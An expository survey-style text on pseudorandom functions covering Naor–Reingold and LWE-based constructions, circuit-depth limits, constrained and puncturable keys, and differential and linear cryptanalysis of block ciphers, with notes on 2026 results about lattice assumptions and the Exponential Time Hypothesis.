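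Depth also affects how efficiently a server can compute on encrypted data. Bogdanov and Rosen describe a server that stores a master key K only in encrypted form, using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute on encrypted values without decrypting them. The server can produce an encryption of F_K(i) for any i, which a client with the decryption key can decrypt. A thief who breaks into the server learns nothing about K. But in current schemes each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted values, so deep circuits need larger ciphertexts or slow steps that remove the noise.

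### Naor and Reingold's function

Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, use powers of a number modulo a prime. Let P and Q be large primes such that Q divides P − 1, and let g have order Q, meaning that g^Q = 1 modulo P and no smaller positive power of g equals 1. All three numbers are public. The key is a list of random numbers a0, a1, …, an modulo Q, and the answer to an n-bit input x is

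F(x) = g^(a0 · product of the a_i with x_i = 1) mod P

For example, let P = 23 and g = 2, which has order 11 because 2^11 = 2,048 = 89·23 + 1. Let a0 = 3 and (a1, a2, a3) = (2, 5, 7). The input 101 selects a1 and a3, so the exponent is 3·2·7 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11. Since 2^9 = 512 = 22·23 + 6, the output is 6. The inputs 000, 100 and 001 give 8, 18 and 12.

The function's security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which states that, given g, g^a and g^b for random a and b, no efficient algorithm can tell g^(ab) from g^c for an independent random c. If we write h for g^a0, the four answers above are h, h^a1, h^a3 and h^(a1·a3). Anyone who could break the assumption could therefore distinguish the function from a random one with four queries. Naor and Reingold proved the converse: if the assumption holds, the function is pseudorandom.

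The assumption would fail if the powers of g covered every non-zero number modulo P, because g^(ab) would then be a square whenever g^a or g^b was a square, and squares modulo a prime are easy to recognise. When g has odd prime order Q, all its powers are squares, so testing for squares gives no information.

The proof treats the function as a tree whose root is labeled g^a0. At level i, the left child has the same label h as its parent, and the right child has the label h^(a_i). Following the bits of x down the tree raises g^a0 to each selected a_i in turn. Multiplying the exponents first gives the same result with a single exponentiation of g. The step from h to the pair (h, h^(a_i)) is not an ordinary generator, because someone who knows only h and g^(a_i) cannot compute it. But the key holder can compute it using a_i, which is enough for both the construction and the proof, which replaces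 the labels with random ones level by level as before.

The proof for the tree construction lost a factor equal to the number of queries, and this proof avoids that loss. Suppose we receive g^a, g^b and g^c and want to know whether c = ab. We pick random u and v, and compute g^(ub+v) and g^(uc+va) from the numbers we have. If c = ab, the second exponent is a times the first. If not, the two exponents are independent and random. By repeating this with new u and v, we can turn one challenge into a fresh pair for each of the attacker's queries. Naor and Reingold credit this improvement to Victor Shoup. If ε bounds the advantage against the assumption, the advantage against the function is at most n·ε for n-bit inputs. With 128-bit inputs, the loss is a factor of 2^7, compared with 2^47 for the tree after 2^40 queries.

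Evaluating the function takes two products. The first multiplies the selected a_i modulo Q to give the exponent of g. For the second, we store g, g^2, g^4, g^8 and so on in advance, and multiply the stored powers that correspond to the 1s in the exponent's binary form. Circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, can compute such products in constant depth and polynomial size. Naor and Reingold needed five layers of gates, and Krause and Lucks reduced this to four. Two layers are too few for any pseudorandom function, and Naor and Reingold left open whether three are enough.

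The answers are powers of g rather than random-looking bit strings, so applications that need bits apply a hash function that shortens each answer to about half the length of Q. Naor and Reingold also give a version that returns one bit per call and is at least as hard to break as factoring the product of two large primes.

### Rounding instead of random error

Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen based a similar function on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo q when each equation has a small random error. The secret is a vector s of d numbers modulo q. Each equation consists of a random vector r and the value r·s + e, where r·s is the inner product and e is the error. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s. Regev showed in 2005 that solving random instances of LWE is at least as hard as certain worst-case problems on lattices, which are regular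 grids of points in many dimensions.

A pseudorandom function cannot add fresh random errors, because it must give the same answer to the same input every time. Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen round the exact value instead. They divide it by q/p, round to the nearest whole number and take the remainder modulo p, where p is much smaller than q. The rounding discards the low-order part of the value, which a random error would have obscured.

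Bogdanov and Rosen illustrate this with q = 27 and p = 3, so we divide by 9 before rounding. The value 17 rounds to 2, even after an error of up to 2 in either direction. The value 3 rounds to 0, but an error of 2 can turn it into 5, which rounds to 1. Twelve of the 27 values are close enough to a boundary for such an error to matter. If q is large enough, almost no values are that close. Rounding a noisy equation then almost always gives the same result as rounding an exact one, so anyone who could recognise rounded products could also recognise LWE equations by rounding them first.

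The key of the full function consists of a random vector a of d numbers modulo q and n matrices S_1, …, S_n, each d × d with small entries. To compute F(x), we start with a, multiply by S_i for each i with x_i = 1, in order, and round every entry of the result. For a toy example with q = 27, p = 3 and two-bit inputs, let a = (4, 10), let S_1 have rows (1, 2) and (1, 1), and let S_2 have rows (1, 1) and (2, 1). On input 11, multiplying by S_1 gives (14, 18). Multiplying that by S_2 gives (50, 32), or (23, 5) modulo 27, which rounds to (0, 1).

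To prove security, we imagine adding a small random error after each multiplication. LWE then implies that the labels at each level of the tree look random. We must also show that the errors rarely change the rounded answer. In the toy example, adding 1 to the 14 leaves the answer at (0, 1), but subtracting 1 changes it to (2, 0). Later matrices multiply earlier errors, so with entries and errors of size at most B, the total error can reach about d^n·B^(n+1). The modulus q must be much larger than that to keep such changes rare.

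For 128-bit inputs and B near √d, q is at least about d^192. A large modulus makes LWE easier, since the known attacks take roughly 2^(d/log2(q/B)) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For 128-bit security, d would have to be about 460,000 and q about 3,600 bits long. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but nobody would deploy such a function. Resisting the known attacks does not require so large a modulus. For a single rounded product, a ratio q/p of about √d appears to be enough, but whether security can be proved for such parameters is an open question in Bogdanov and Rosen's survey.

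A designer can avoid the large modulus by accepting more depth. The rounded inner product of a secret vector and a random public one is a weak pseudorandom function, so it can be used in the synthesizer construction. That construction rounds at each of its seven levels, before errors can accumulate, so the modulus q no longer has to grow exponentially with input length.

### How shallow is too shallow

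If an efficient learner can predict every function computed by a certain type of circuit, no circuit of that type can compute a pseudorandom function. The main results below are for circuits with n input bits, and "quasi-polynomial" means n raised to a power of log n.

| Circuits | What the learner needs | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| A single threshold gate | Random examples | Polynomial |
| An OR of polynomially many ANDs | Chosen queries | Polynomial |
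| Constant depth, AND and OR gates | Random examples | Quasi-polynomial |
| Constant depth, plus gates that count modulo a prime p | Chosen queries | Quasi-polynomial |
| Constant depth, threshold gates | Chosen queries | More than polynomial, if Diffie–Hellman or LWE is hard |

Linial, Mansour and Nisan found the learner for constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates. They proved that a weighted sum of XORs, each involving only a few input bits, closely approximates the output of any such circuit of polynomial size. The learner uses random examples to estimate how strongly the output correlates with each small XOR, and uses these correlations as the weights. With 128-bit inputs, there are about 276 million XORs of up to five bits, so the method is feasible when five bits are enough, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of bits per XOR.

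A querier who can choose the inputs can distinguish constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates from random functions much faster. The querier picks a random input, flips one random bit of it and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changes half the time for a random function with one-bit answers but rarely for a constant-depth circuit, so a modest number of repetitions is enough to distinguish the two.

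A single gate that counts modulo 2 defeats both methods, because it can compute the XOR of all the input bits, which changes whenever any one bit flips. In 2016, Carmosino and colleagues found a learner for circuits with gates that count modulo any one fixed prime. They used the target function to construct a generator whose outputs also have small circuits of this type. Earlier work on the limits of these circuits had supplied a test that distinguishes such outputs from random strings, and they converted this test into a predictor for the target. The conversion needs the target's values at particular inputs, so the learner must choose its queries. Their method does not extend to circuits that count modulo two different primes, such as the mod-2/mod-3 candidates.

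Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both functions in this section, which gives the last row of the table. The functions also limit what mathematicians can prove about circuits. Many proofs that a function has no small circuit of some type rely on a property that every function with such a circuit has and at least half of all functions lack. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that if the property can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the function's table, the check can distinguish a pseudorandom function with such a circuit from a random function. A querier can keep the table small by fixing most of the input bits. So if small circuits of some type can compute a sufficiently secure pseudorandom function, no proof that relies on such an easily checked property can show that a function has no small circuit of that type. Naor and Reingold's results imply that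 constant-depth threshold circuits can compute such a pseudorandom function if factoring is hard enough.

### The assumptions in December 2026

A large quantum computer would break Naor and Reingold's function. As Fernandez (2026) recounts in *Beyond LWE*, Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can find discrete logarithms (recover a from g and g^a) in polynomial time. In the example modulo 23, the answers to 000 and 100 are 8 and 18. Since 8^2 = 64 = 18 modulo 23, the attacker learns that a1 = 2. Squaring the answer to 001 gives 12^2 = 144 = 6, which correctly predicts the answer to 101. Shor's method also factors integers, so it breaks the version based on factoring.

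No one has found a comparable weakness in LWE, although researchers have claimed to. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, but withdrew the claim later that month after two researchers independently found an error. Daniel Simon claimed a related algorithm in August 2026. Within days, critics found a counterexample to one of its lemmas, and other researchers later proved that the procedure discards information it needs. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that the latest revision does not repair it.

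Anthropic's result of November 2026 stands, but it applies to structured lattices. Designers often replace the large matrices of LWE with polynomials of degree below N, multiplied modulo X^N + 1, where N is a power of two. Each polynomial replaces an N-by-N matrix, which reduces the number of entries by a factor of N. Ring-LWE uses single polynomials, and Module-LWE uses short vectors of r polynomials, where r is the rank. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new quantum algorithm solves some versions of both problems in time N^(poly(r)·log N), where poly(r) is a polynomial in r. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial in N.

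The result therefore does not affect Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen's function with unstructured matrices. It does affect variants that save space by using polynomials modulo X^N + 1, if their proofs rely on a version of Ring-LWE or low-rank Module-LWE that the algorithm solves. Those proofs now guarantee at most quasi-polynomial security against a quantum attacker as N grows. This is not in itself an attack on these variants, which could be secure even if the assumptions behind their proofs are false.

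In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are no longer considered hard for quantum computers, and expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured LWE despite its larger keys. Anthropic's other findings support that choice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. The group considers this meaningful evidence for their security.

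The attack on structured lattices is too slow to be practical at the sizes in use today. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the standardised lattice schemes use N = 256, 512 or 1,024, well below the sizes at which the algorithm helps. The review group estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, the NIST standard for exchanging keys. ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by raising r while keeping N at 256. Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), stresses that the running time is exponential in a power of r, so the threat to such schemes may depend on whether anyone can improve that part of the algorithm.

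Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they announced on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They name no algorithm, so nobody can infer from the statement whether Diffie–Hellman or any other particular assumption is affected.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Another result from 2026 limits how secure a very small circuit can be. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause is an OR of at most three variables or their negations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the 1999 conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs 2^(cv) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes 2^(O(v·log log v/√(log v))) steps, up to a polynomial factor.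 Anthropic later published its own refutation.

Suppose a pseudorandom function has a k-bit key, a circuit whose size is proportional to k, and answers of at least k/c bits for some whole number c. A distinguisher can then use the new algorithm as follows:

1. Query any 2c different inputs, which gives at least 2k bits of answers.
2. Write down 2c copies of the circuit, one for each input, all with the same unknown key. Since c is constant, their total size is still proportional to k.
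3. Introduce a variable for the output of each gate, and add clauses that force it to have the right value. For an AND gate with inputs x and y and output z, the clauses state that z implies x, that z implies y, and that x and y together imply z.
4. Add clauses that set the circuits' outputs to the oracle's answers, run the algorithm, and output 1 if it finds that the clauses are satisfiable.

As with exhaustive key search, this is wrong only if some key fits a random function's answers, which has probability at most 2^(-k). The number of variables is proportional to k, so the running time is 2^(O(k·log log k/√(log k))), which is below 2^(δk) for every δ > 0 and large enough k. Functions of this kind therefore cannot have 2^(Ω(k)) security, meaning security against every attacker who takes fewer than 2^(δk) steps for some fixed δ > 0.

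The argument needs both conditions. If each answer is a single bit, the distinguisher must collect more than k of them, and the copies of the circuit contain on the order of k^2 gates, which makes the algorithm slower than trying every key. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, where the translation to 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no advantage. The two functions in this section never had 2^(Ω(k)) security, because their keys are much longer than the secrets an attacker has to find.

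No practical key is affected. If we ignore the constant in the exponent, the factor log log v/√(log v) is 1 when v = 2^16, about the number of gates in a circuit for AES, so the formula gives no saving. The factor falls to one half only at v = 2^256. The algorithm itself helps only on even larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

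Even in theory, the loss of security is small. The new algorithm is consistent with an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes this and shows that the hypothesis is equivalent to 3-SAT having no algorithm that takes 2^(v^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. If that hypothesis is true, this attack cannot rule out functions with small circuits that withstand, for example, 2^(k^0.99) steps.

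## Giving out a key that works on only some inputs

In the constructions so far, anyone with the key can compute the function on every input, while everyone else can only send queries. Some applications need a key that works on only certain inputs, and the outputs on all other inputs must still look random to its holder.

A constrained pseudorandom function lets the owner of the master key K give out keys that work on only some inputs. Boneh and Waters proposed the idea under this name in *Constrained Pseudorandom Functions and Their Applications* (2013), and two other teams proposed it independently. The owner runs an extra algorithm that takes K and a set S of inputs and returns a constrained key, which computes F_K(x) for every x in S. In the security game, the attacker can request constrained keys for several sets and the function's values at individual inputs. It then names an input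 that none of these requests cover, receives either the function's true value there or a random string, and has to tell which it received. In a puncturable pseudorandom function, each constrained key works on every input except one or a short list.

If S is small, any pseudorandom function works, because the owner can hand over a list of its outputs on S. But for a function with 128-bit inputs and one excluded input, that list would have 2^128 − 1 entries.

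### Puncturing the tree

The tree built from a generator supports puncturing without any change. To puncture it at x, the owner follows the path from the root to x and records the label of each path node's sibling. These labels and x form the punctured key.

For x = 101, the path goes through the nodes 1, 10 and 101, so the key consists of the labels of 0, 11 and 100. The label of 0 gives the answers to the four inputs that begin with 0, the label of 11 gives the answers to 110 and 111, and the label of 100 is the answer to 100. To compute the answer to 110, the holder applies G to the label of 11 and keeps the first half. The holder can compute every answer except the one to 101, which would require the label of 10, 1 or the root.

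With 128-bit inputs and labels, the punctured key consists of 128 labels (2,048 bytes) plus 16 bytes for x, compared with 16 bytes for the master key. The holder can also exclude more inputs without the owner's help. To exclude 000 as well, the holder derives the labels of 01 and 001 from the label of 0, then deletes the label of 0. *Multi-Copy Security in Quantum Cryptography and More* (2025) points out that the key grows only polynomially with the number of excluded inputs. For 1,024 excluded inputs, the key takes at most about 1.9 MB.

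Two keys that each exclude a different input can together compute everything the master key can, because each works on the input that the other excludes. To keep someone from evaluating the function on either of two inputs, the owner must therefore exclude both from every key that person gets.

### Knowing every answer but one

Suppose first that the attacker names x before seeing anything. To prove that the missing answer looks random, we replace labels along the path. The holder of the key for 101 never sees the root label, so we can replace its two children with random strings. The label of 1 is now random and the holder doesn't see it either, so we can replace its children too, and then the children of 10. After three replacements, the answer to 101 is a random string unrelated to the key. We then undo the replacements that affected the key. Bogdanov and Rosen bound the total loss for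 n-bit inputs by 2n·ε, where ε is the bound for the generator. With n = 128 and ε = 2^(-100), the attacker's advantage is at most 2^(-92).

The number of answers the holder computes does not appear in this bound. With 20-bit inputs, the holder can quickly list all 1,048,575 other answers, and the remaining one still looks random. The holder cannot recognise the correct answer even when shown it, since doing so would distinguish it from a random string.

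Not every pseudorandom function has this property. Someone who knows all the other outputs of a permutation on 20-bit blocks can find the missing one by elimination. The XOR of two permutations also fails, because its values over all inputs XOR to zero. A querier in the ordinary distinguishing game could learn little because it saw few answers, but the holder of this key has code that computes every other output, and only the difficulty of running the generator backwards protects the missing one.

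Bogdanov and Rosen prove that every securely puncturable function is pseudorandom, with security loss of at most a factor of q against a distinguisher that makes q queries. They suspect that the converse is false, because an ordinary distinguisher gets only answers to its queries, not code.

### When the attacker chooses later

Placing the random labels requires knowing the path to x. If the attacker can collect answers and constrained keys before naming x, what it received may already depend on some of the labels along that path. Random labels placed there afterwards would contradict those keys.

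The simplest remedy is to guess x at the start and give up if the guess is wrong. The guess is right with probability 2^(-n), so the bound grows by a factor of 2^n. For 128-bit inputs, the bound becomes 2^136·ε, which is useless unless the generator's seeds are much longer than 128 bits.

Fuchsbauer, Konstantinov and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Security of Constrained PRFs*, found a guess that is more likely to be right than a guess of x, for keys that cover all inputs with a given prefix. They guess which of the attacker's q queries will be the first to agree with x on the first half of its bits. This guess is right with probability 1/q. A correct guess identifies the node halfway down the path when the game first computes its label, so the proof can put a random label there.

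Originally, the node to be replaced was n levels below the nearest random label. Now the distance is n/2, at the cost of a factor q for the guess and a factor 3 for the extra intermediate games. After log2(n) rounds the distance is 1, where the generator's security applies directly, so the total loss is (3q)^(log2 n). Stopping early and guessing the last few bits of the path outright gives a better bound. For 2^32 queries, the loss factors are:

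| Input length | Guessing all of x | Guessing in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2^136 | about 2^105 |
| 1,024 bits | 2^1035 | about 2^206 |

A factor of 2^105 is still far too large for 128-bit seeds. Hohenberger, Koppula and Waters (2014), in *Adaptively Secure Puncturable Pseudorandom Functions in the Standard Model*, reduced the loss to a polynomial factor, but their function needs program obfuscation, which is much less practical than a tree. Cheng and Jaeger (2025), in *Adaptive Security for Constrained PRFs*, observed that designers usually either ignore late choices or add an idealised hash function themselves. They gave a stronger definition that covers late choices, and proved in idealised models that practical functions based on the cascade satisfy it. They used this definition to analyse searchable encryption and a method of protecting stored keys.

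### Richer sets of inputs

A key for all inputs with a given prefix is just the label of one internal node. A few such labels cover an interval. For the inputs from 001 to 110, for example, the labels of 001, 01, 10 and 110 are enough. Other sets need stronger assumptions:

| Inputs the key covers | Assumption | Secure if holders pool their keys? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes and intervals | One-way functions | Yes |
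| Any pattern of fixed and free bits | Multilinear maps | Yes |
| Any circuit of bounded depth | Lattice problems | No, one key only |
| Any circuit | Multilinear maps or obfuscation | Yes |

Keys that work only on inputs with certain bits fixed are useful for broadcasting to a changing group of subscribers. Suppose each input is a string with one bit per subscriber, and subscriber i has a key that works on all strings with a 1 in position i. To reach a group, the broadcaster writes 1 for each member and 0 for everyone else, and encrypts the message with the function's output on that string. Excluded subscribers cannot compute the output even if they pool their keys, since each of their keys works only on strings with a 1 in a position where this string has a 0.

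Boneh and Waters built such keys from a version of Naor and Reingold's function with two secret numbers for each input position, one for each value of the bit. A constrained key contains the part of the secret product that the fixed bits determine and both numbers for each free position, all hidden in exponents. To evaluate the function, the holder has to multiply these hidden exponents together, which is infeasible in an ordinary Diffie–Hellman group. A multilinear map makes a limited number of these multiplications possible. The proof assumes that a map that can multiply n + 1 hidden numbers does not help anyone recognise a product of n + 2.

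This proof also loses a factor of 2^n when the attacker chooses x late. Fuchsbauer and colleagues showed that any proof for this function that runs the attacker only once, without rewinding it, must lose an exponential factor. More seriously, cryptographers have broken many of the proposed multilinear maps.

Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan, in *Constrained Key-Homomorphic PRFs from Standard Lattice Assumptions*, avoided multilinear maps. Their constraint is a circuit C that returns 0 on allowed inputs and 1 on excluded ones. For each bit c_i in the description of C, the key contains a noisy version of s·(A_i − c_i·G), where s is the secret vector, A_i is a public random matrix and G is a fixed public matrix. The holder can combine these values gate by gate to run C on any input x, which gives a noisy version of s·(A_x − C(x)·G), where the matrix A_x depends only on x. If C(x) = 0, this is s·A_x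 plus noise, and rounding it gives the function's output. If C(x) = 1, the extra term s·G hides the output.

Rounding could occasionally give the holder a different answer from the owner's, because their noise differs. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan therefore assume, in addition to LWE, that a problem called one-dimensional SIS is hard. The problem is to find small coefficients, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of given random numbers equal zero modulo q. Anyone who could find an input where the two answers differ could solve this problem.

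Anyone who holds keys for two different circuits can break the security completely. The circuits' descriptions differ in some bit i, so one key contains s·A_i plus noise and the other contains s·(A_i − G) plus noise. Their difference is s·G plus noise. G multiplies each entry of s by 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the holder can recover the entries bit by bit despite the noise. This makes the construction unsuitable for the broadcast scheme, where excluded subscribers may cooperate.

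In *Collusion-Resistant Constrained PRFs for Compute-&-Compare Predicates from LWE*, Cheng and Goyal (2026) made the first substantial progress on this problem from standard LWE. Their keys stay secure when holders pool them, both for constraints that apply a function to the input and compare the result with a fixed value, and for a generalised form of interval. Earlier constructions believed to resist quantum computers could handle nothing more general than prefixes with several keys.

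### Hiding which input is missing

A punctured tree key reveals which input it excludes, since anyone can see that the labels 0, 11 and 100 cover every leaf except 101. Boneh, Lewi and Wu, in *Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately*, asked for keys that hide their constraints. Someone given a key for one of two constraints should be unable to tell which of the two the key was made for.

In *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions*, Boneh, Kim and Montgomery construct a punctured key that works on every input except one, x, without revealing x to the key's holder. They encrypt x inside a key like Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan's, and the holder compares each input with the encrypted x without learning the outcome. At x, the key returns a wrong answer that looks just like a right one.

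This lets a client look up an entry in a database without revealing which one, provided that two servers hold copies and do not cooperate. The client sends the first server a master key K, and the server returns the sum of F_K(i)·D_i over all entries D_i. When the client later decides it wants entry x, it sends the second server a key punctured at x, and that server computes the same sum with its key. The client subtracts one sum from the other, which cancels every term except the one for x and leaves D_x times a number the client can compute. The first server can finish its work and go offline before the client has chosen x.

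*Private Constrained PRFs (and More) from LWE* (Brakerski, Tsabary and colleagues, 2017) extended hidden constraints to general circuits. *Privately Constrained PRFs from DCR* (2026) gives the first private puncturing from a different kind of number-theoretic assumption, decisional composite residuosity. Under this assumption, it is hard to tell N-th powers modulo N² from other numbers when N is the product of two large primes. A large quantum computer could break the assumption by factoring N.

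### Puncturing a key inside a program

Sahai and Waters used puncturing to turn secret-key encryption into public-key encryption. Their secret-key scheme is the same as the earlier one for weak pseudorandom functions, except that the sender first stretches the random n-bit r to 2n bits with a generator G. The ciphertext is y = G(r) together with F_K(y) XOR m. To let anyone encrypt, the key's owner publishes a scrambled program that contains K, takes m and r, and returns the ciphertext.

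Ideally, the scrambled program would reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn by querying it, but this is impossible for most kinds of function. Sahai and Waters therefore relied on a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. This does not directly promise that K stays hidden. The proof gets around that in four steps:

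1. Replace y in the ciphertext under attack with a random 2n-bit string. The generator's security implies that nobody notices.
2. There are 2^(2n) such strings and G produces at most 2^n of them, so y is almost certainly not an output of G. The published program then never evaluates F_K at y.
3. Replace K in the program with a key punctured at y. The program's outputs do not change, so nobody can tell the scrambled versions apart.
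4. The attacker now has, at most, a key punctured at y, so F_K(y) looks random. Replace it with a random string, which hides m completely.

If ε bounds the attacker's advantage against each of the three components, the attacker's advantage in telling apart the encryptions of two messages is at most 6ε + 2·2^(-n). The game picks y at random, so the attacker cannot choose it late, and the tree's small loss applies.

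When Bogdanov and Rosen wrote their survey, it was unclear whether such obfuscation was possible, and attackers had broken the existing candidates. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, researchers built it in 2021 from LWE and three other well-studied assumptions. One of these assumptions involves groups in which quantum computers can find discrete logarithms, so the construction would not be secure against a large quantum computer.

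Constrained functions alone do not seem to be enough for public-key encryption. Langrehr (2025), in *Limits on the Power of Constrained PRFs and Identity-based Cryptography*, proved that no black-box construction can turn them into a protocol that lets two strangers agree on a secret key, whatever sets of inputs the constrained keys cover. Bi, Dai and Ma (2025), in *Limits on the Power of Private Constrained PRFs*, proved the same for functions that hide their constraints but are secure only when a single constrained key is given out. Sahai and Waters avoid such limits because the obfuscator works on the function's code.

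### Compact keys for secure computation

In secure computation, two parties compute a function of their private data without showing the data to each other. Many protocols use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. A computation can need millions of transfers, so the parties prefer to prepare random ones in advance. For each random transfer, the sender holds two random strings s_0 and s_1, and the receiver holds a random bit b and the string s_b.

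Dung Bui, Geoffroy Couteau and colleagues found a way to generate any number of these from short keys, which they present in LIP6's *Fast Public-Key Silent OT and More from Constrained Naor-Reingold* (2024). It combines a constrained function F with a weak pseudorandom function w that returns one bit:

1. The sender holds two master keys, K_0 and K_1. The receiver holds a key k for w.
2. The receiver also gets a constrained version of K_0 that works where w_k(x) = 0, and a constrained version of K_1 that works where w_k(x) = 1.
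3. For each public random input x, the sender computes s_0 and s_1 as the answers of F under K_0 and K_1. The receiver computes b = w_k(x), and then s_b with the constrained key that works at x.

The sender does not know k, so b looks random to it. The other string looks random to the receiver, because x is outside the set that the other constrained key covers. After setup, the parties generate the strings without communicating. They can then use the strings to transfer one of the sender's real messages, m_0 or m_1. If the receiver wants m_c, it sends d = b XOR c. The sender replies with m_0 XOR s_d and m_1 XOR s_(1 XOR d), and the receiver uses s_b to recover m_c. For 128-bit messages, the parties send 257 bits in total.

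The constrained keys must be able to evaluate w, so they are more efficient when w is simple. Bui, Couteau and colleagues therefore combine a modified version of Naor and Reingold's function with low-complexity weak pseudorandom functions. They also extend the method so that the parties can set up their keys by publishing public keys.

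## Testing a block cipher with fewer rounds than the full design

AES has no security proof from a simpler assumption, unlike the tree, the Feistel network and the lattice functions. According to *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard*, confidence in AES comes from decades of attacks on versions with fewer rounds, and the existing proofs cover only particular families of attack.

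Cryptanalysts measure a cipher's strength as follows:

1. Cut the cipher down to r rounds and look for a distinguisher. It counts if it needs fewer queries than there are blocks and less time than trying every key.
2. Increase r until no known method works.
3. Subtract the largest broken r from the number of rounds in the full design. The result is the security margin.

A key-recovery attack can also serve as a distinguisher. Adding one round can sharply increase the work an attack requires. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) put the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES at about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps. An ordinary computer can carry out the first two, but nobody can carry out the third.

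### Following a difference

Differential cryptanalysis encrypts pairs of plaintexts with a fixed XOR difference and checks whether some output difference appears too often. Speck32/64, a small cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2013, makes a convenient example. It has 32-bit blocks, 64-bit keys and 22 rounds. Each round changes two 16-bit words:

- To get the new left word, rotate the left word seven places to the right, add the right word modulo 2^16, and XOR in the round key.
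- To get the new right word, rotate the old right word two places to the left and XOR in the new left word.

XORing the same key into both members of a pair leaves their difference unchanged, and a rotation only moves the differing bits. Addition is less predictable because a carry can spread a difference to higher bits. If one of the added words differs in a single bit, the sum differs in only that bit with probability 1/2. For the top bit, the probability is 1 because the carry out of it is discarded.

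Suppose two plaintexts differ only in bit 6 of the left word, counting from 0. The first rotation moves this difference to the top position, so after one round the two words each differ in exactly their top bit. One path this difference can then follow has probability 1/2 in the second round, 1/4 in the third and 1/16 in the fourth. If we treat the rounds as independent, the output difference at the end of this path appears after four rounds with probability at least 1/128. For a random permutation, the probability is about 2^(-32).

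With 512 pairs, the attacker therefore expects at least four matches from the cipher and has at most about a 2% chance of seeing none. A random permutation would have only about a 2^(-23) chance of producing any match. In general, detecting a difference that survives with probability p takes about 1/p pairs, or a few times that many for greater certainty, as long as p is well above the probability for a random permutation.

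An attacker who cannot choose plaintexts has to wait for pairs with the required difference to occur by chance. In *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*, Sun, List and Zhang (2026) trace the conversion from chosen to known plaintexts to Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who publicly introduced differential cryptanalysis. The attack on four-round Speck uses 512 pairs, which requires 1,024 chosen plaintexts. With random plaintexts, it requires about two million (2^21). These form about 2^41 pairs, and a fraction 2^(-32) of them, or about 512, have the required difference.

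In the early 1990s, Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to attack all 16 rounds of DES with 2^47 chosen plaintexts, or about 1.1 petabytes of data. Theirs was the first attack on full DES that took less time than trying every key.

### Following a bias

Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui applied to DES in 1993, requires the attacker to know the plaintexts but not to choose them. The attacker looks for a set of input and output bits whose XOR is 0 with probability 1/2 + e, where the bias e may be positive or negative. The sign of the bias can depend on the key, but it is the same for every plaintext encrypted under that key, so the surplus of 0s or 1s grows as the attacker collects data.

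If the cipher's bias toward zero is e, then N samples contain about eN more zeros than the N/2 expected from a fair coin, whose count typically varies by (√N)/2. For e = 2^(-10) and N = 1/e² = 2^20, the surplus is 1,024 and the typical variation is 512, so the evidence is suggestive. With four times as much data, the surplus is four times the typical variation and would rarely arise by chance. If the bias were half as large, equally strong evidence would require four times as many samples.

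A random permutation also has small accidental biases. The corresponding correlations, defined as twice the bias, are typically about 2^(-n/2) for n-bit blocks. *Masked Differential-linear Distinguishers and Quantum Approaches* (2026) uses the same scale for a toy cipher with 12-bit blocks, where it is 1/64. A correlation of that size is therefore not evidence against a cipher.

In 1994, Matsui recovered a full DES key with 2^43 known plaintexts, or about 70 terabytes. This was a sixteenth of the data that Biham and Shamir's attack required, and Matsui did not need to choose the plaintexts.

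### Following a set of plaintexts through AES

AES arranges its 16-byte block in a four-by-four grid. A round has four steps:

- SubBytes replaces each byte using a fixed one-to-one table, called the S-box.
- ShiftRows rotates the rows by different amounts, which sends the four bytes of each column to four different columns.
- MixColumns replaces each byte of a column with a weighted XOR of all four.
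- AddRoundKey XORs in the round key.

AES-128 XORs a key into the plaintext and then applies ten rounds, the last without MixColumns. Versions with longer keys have 12 or 14 rounds.

The designers chose these steps to limit differential and linear attacks. Any sequence of differences through four rounds passes through at least 25 S-boxes, and it passes through each with probability at most 2^(-6), so the whole sequence has probability at most 2^(-150). Only 2^127 pairs of plaintexts have any given difference, so an attacker cannot expect even one pair to follow the sequence.

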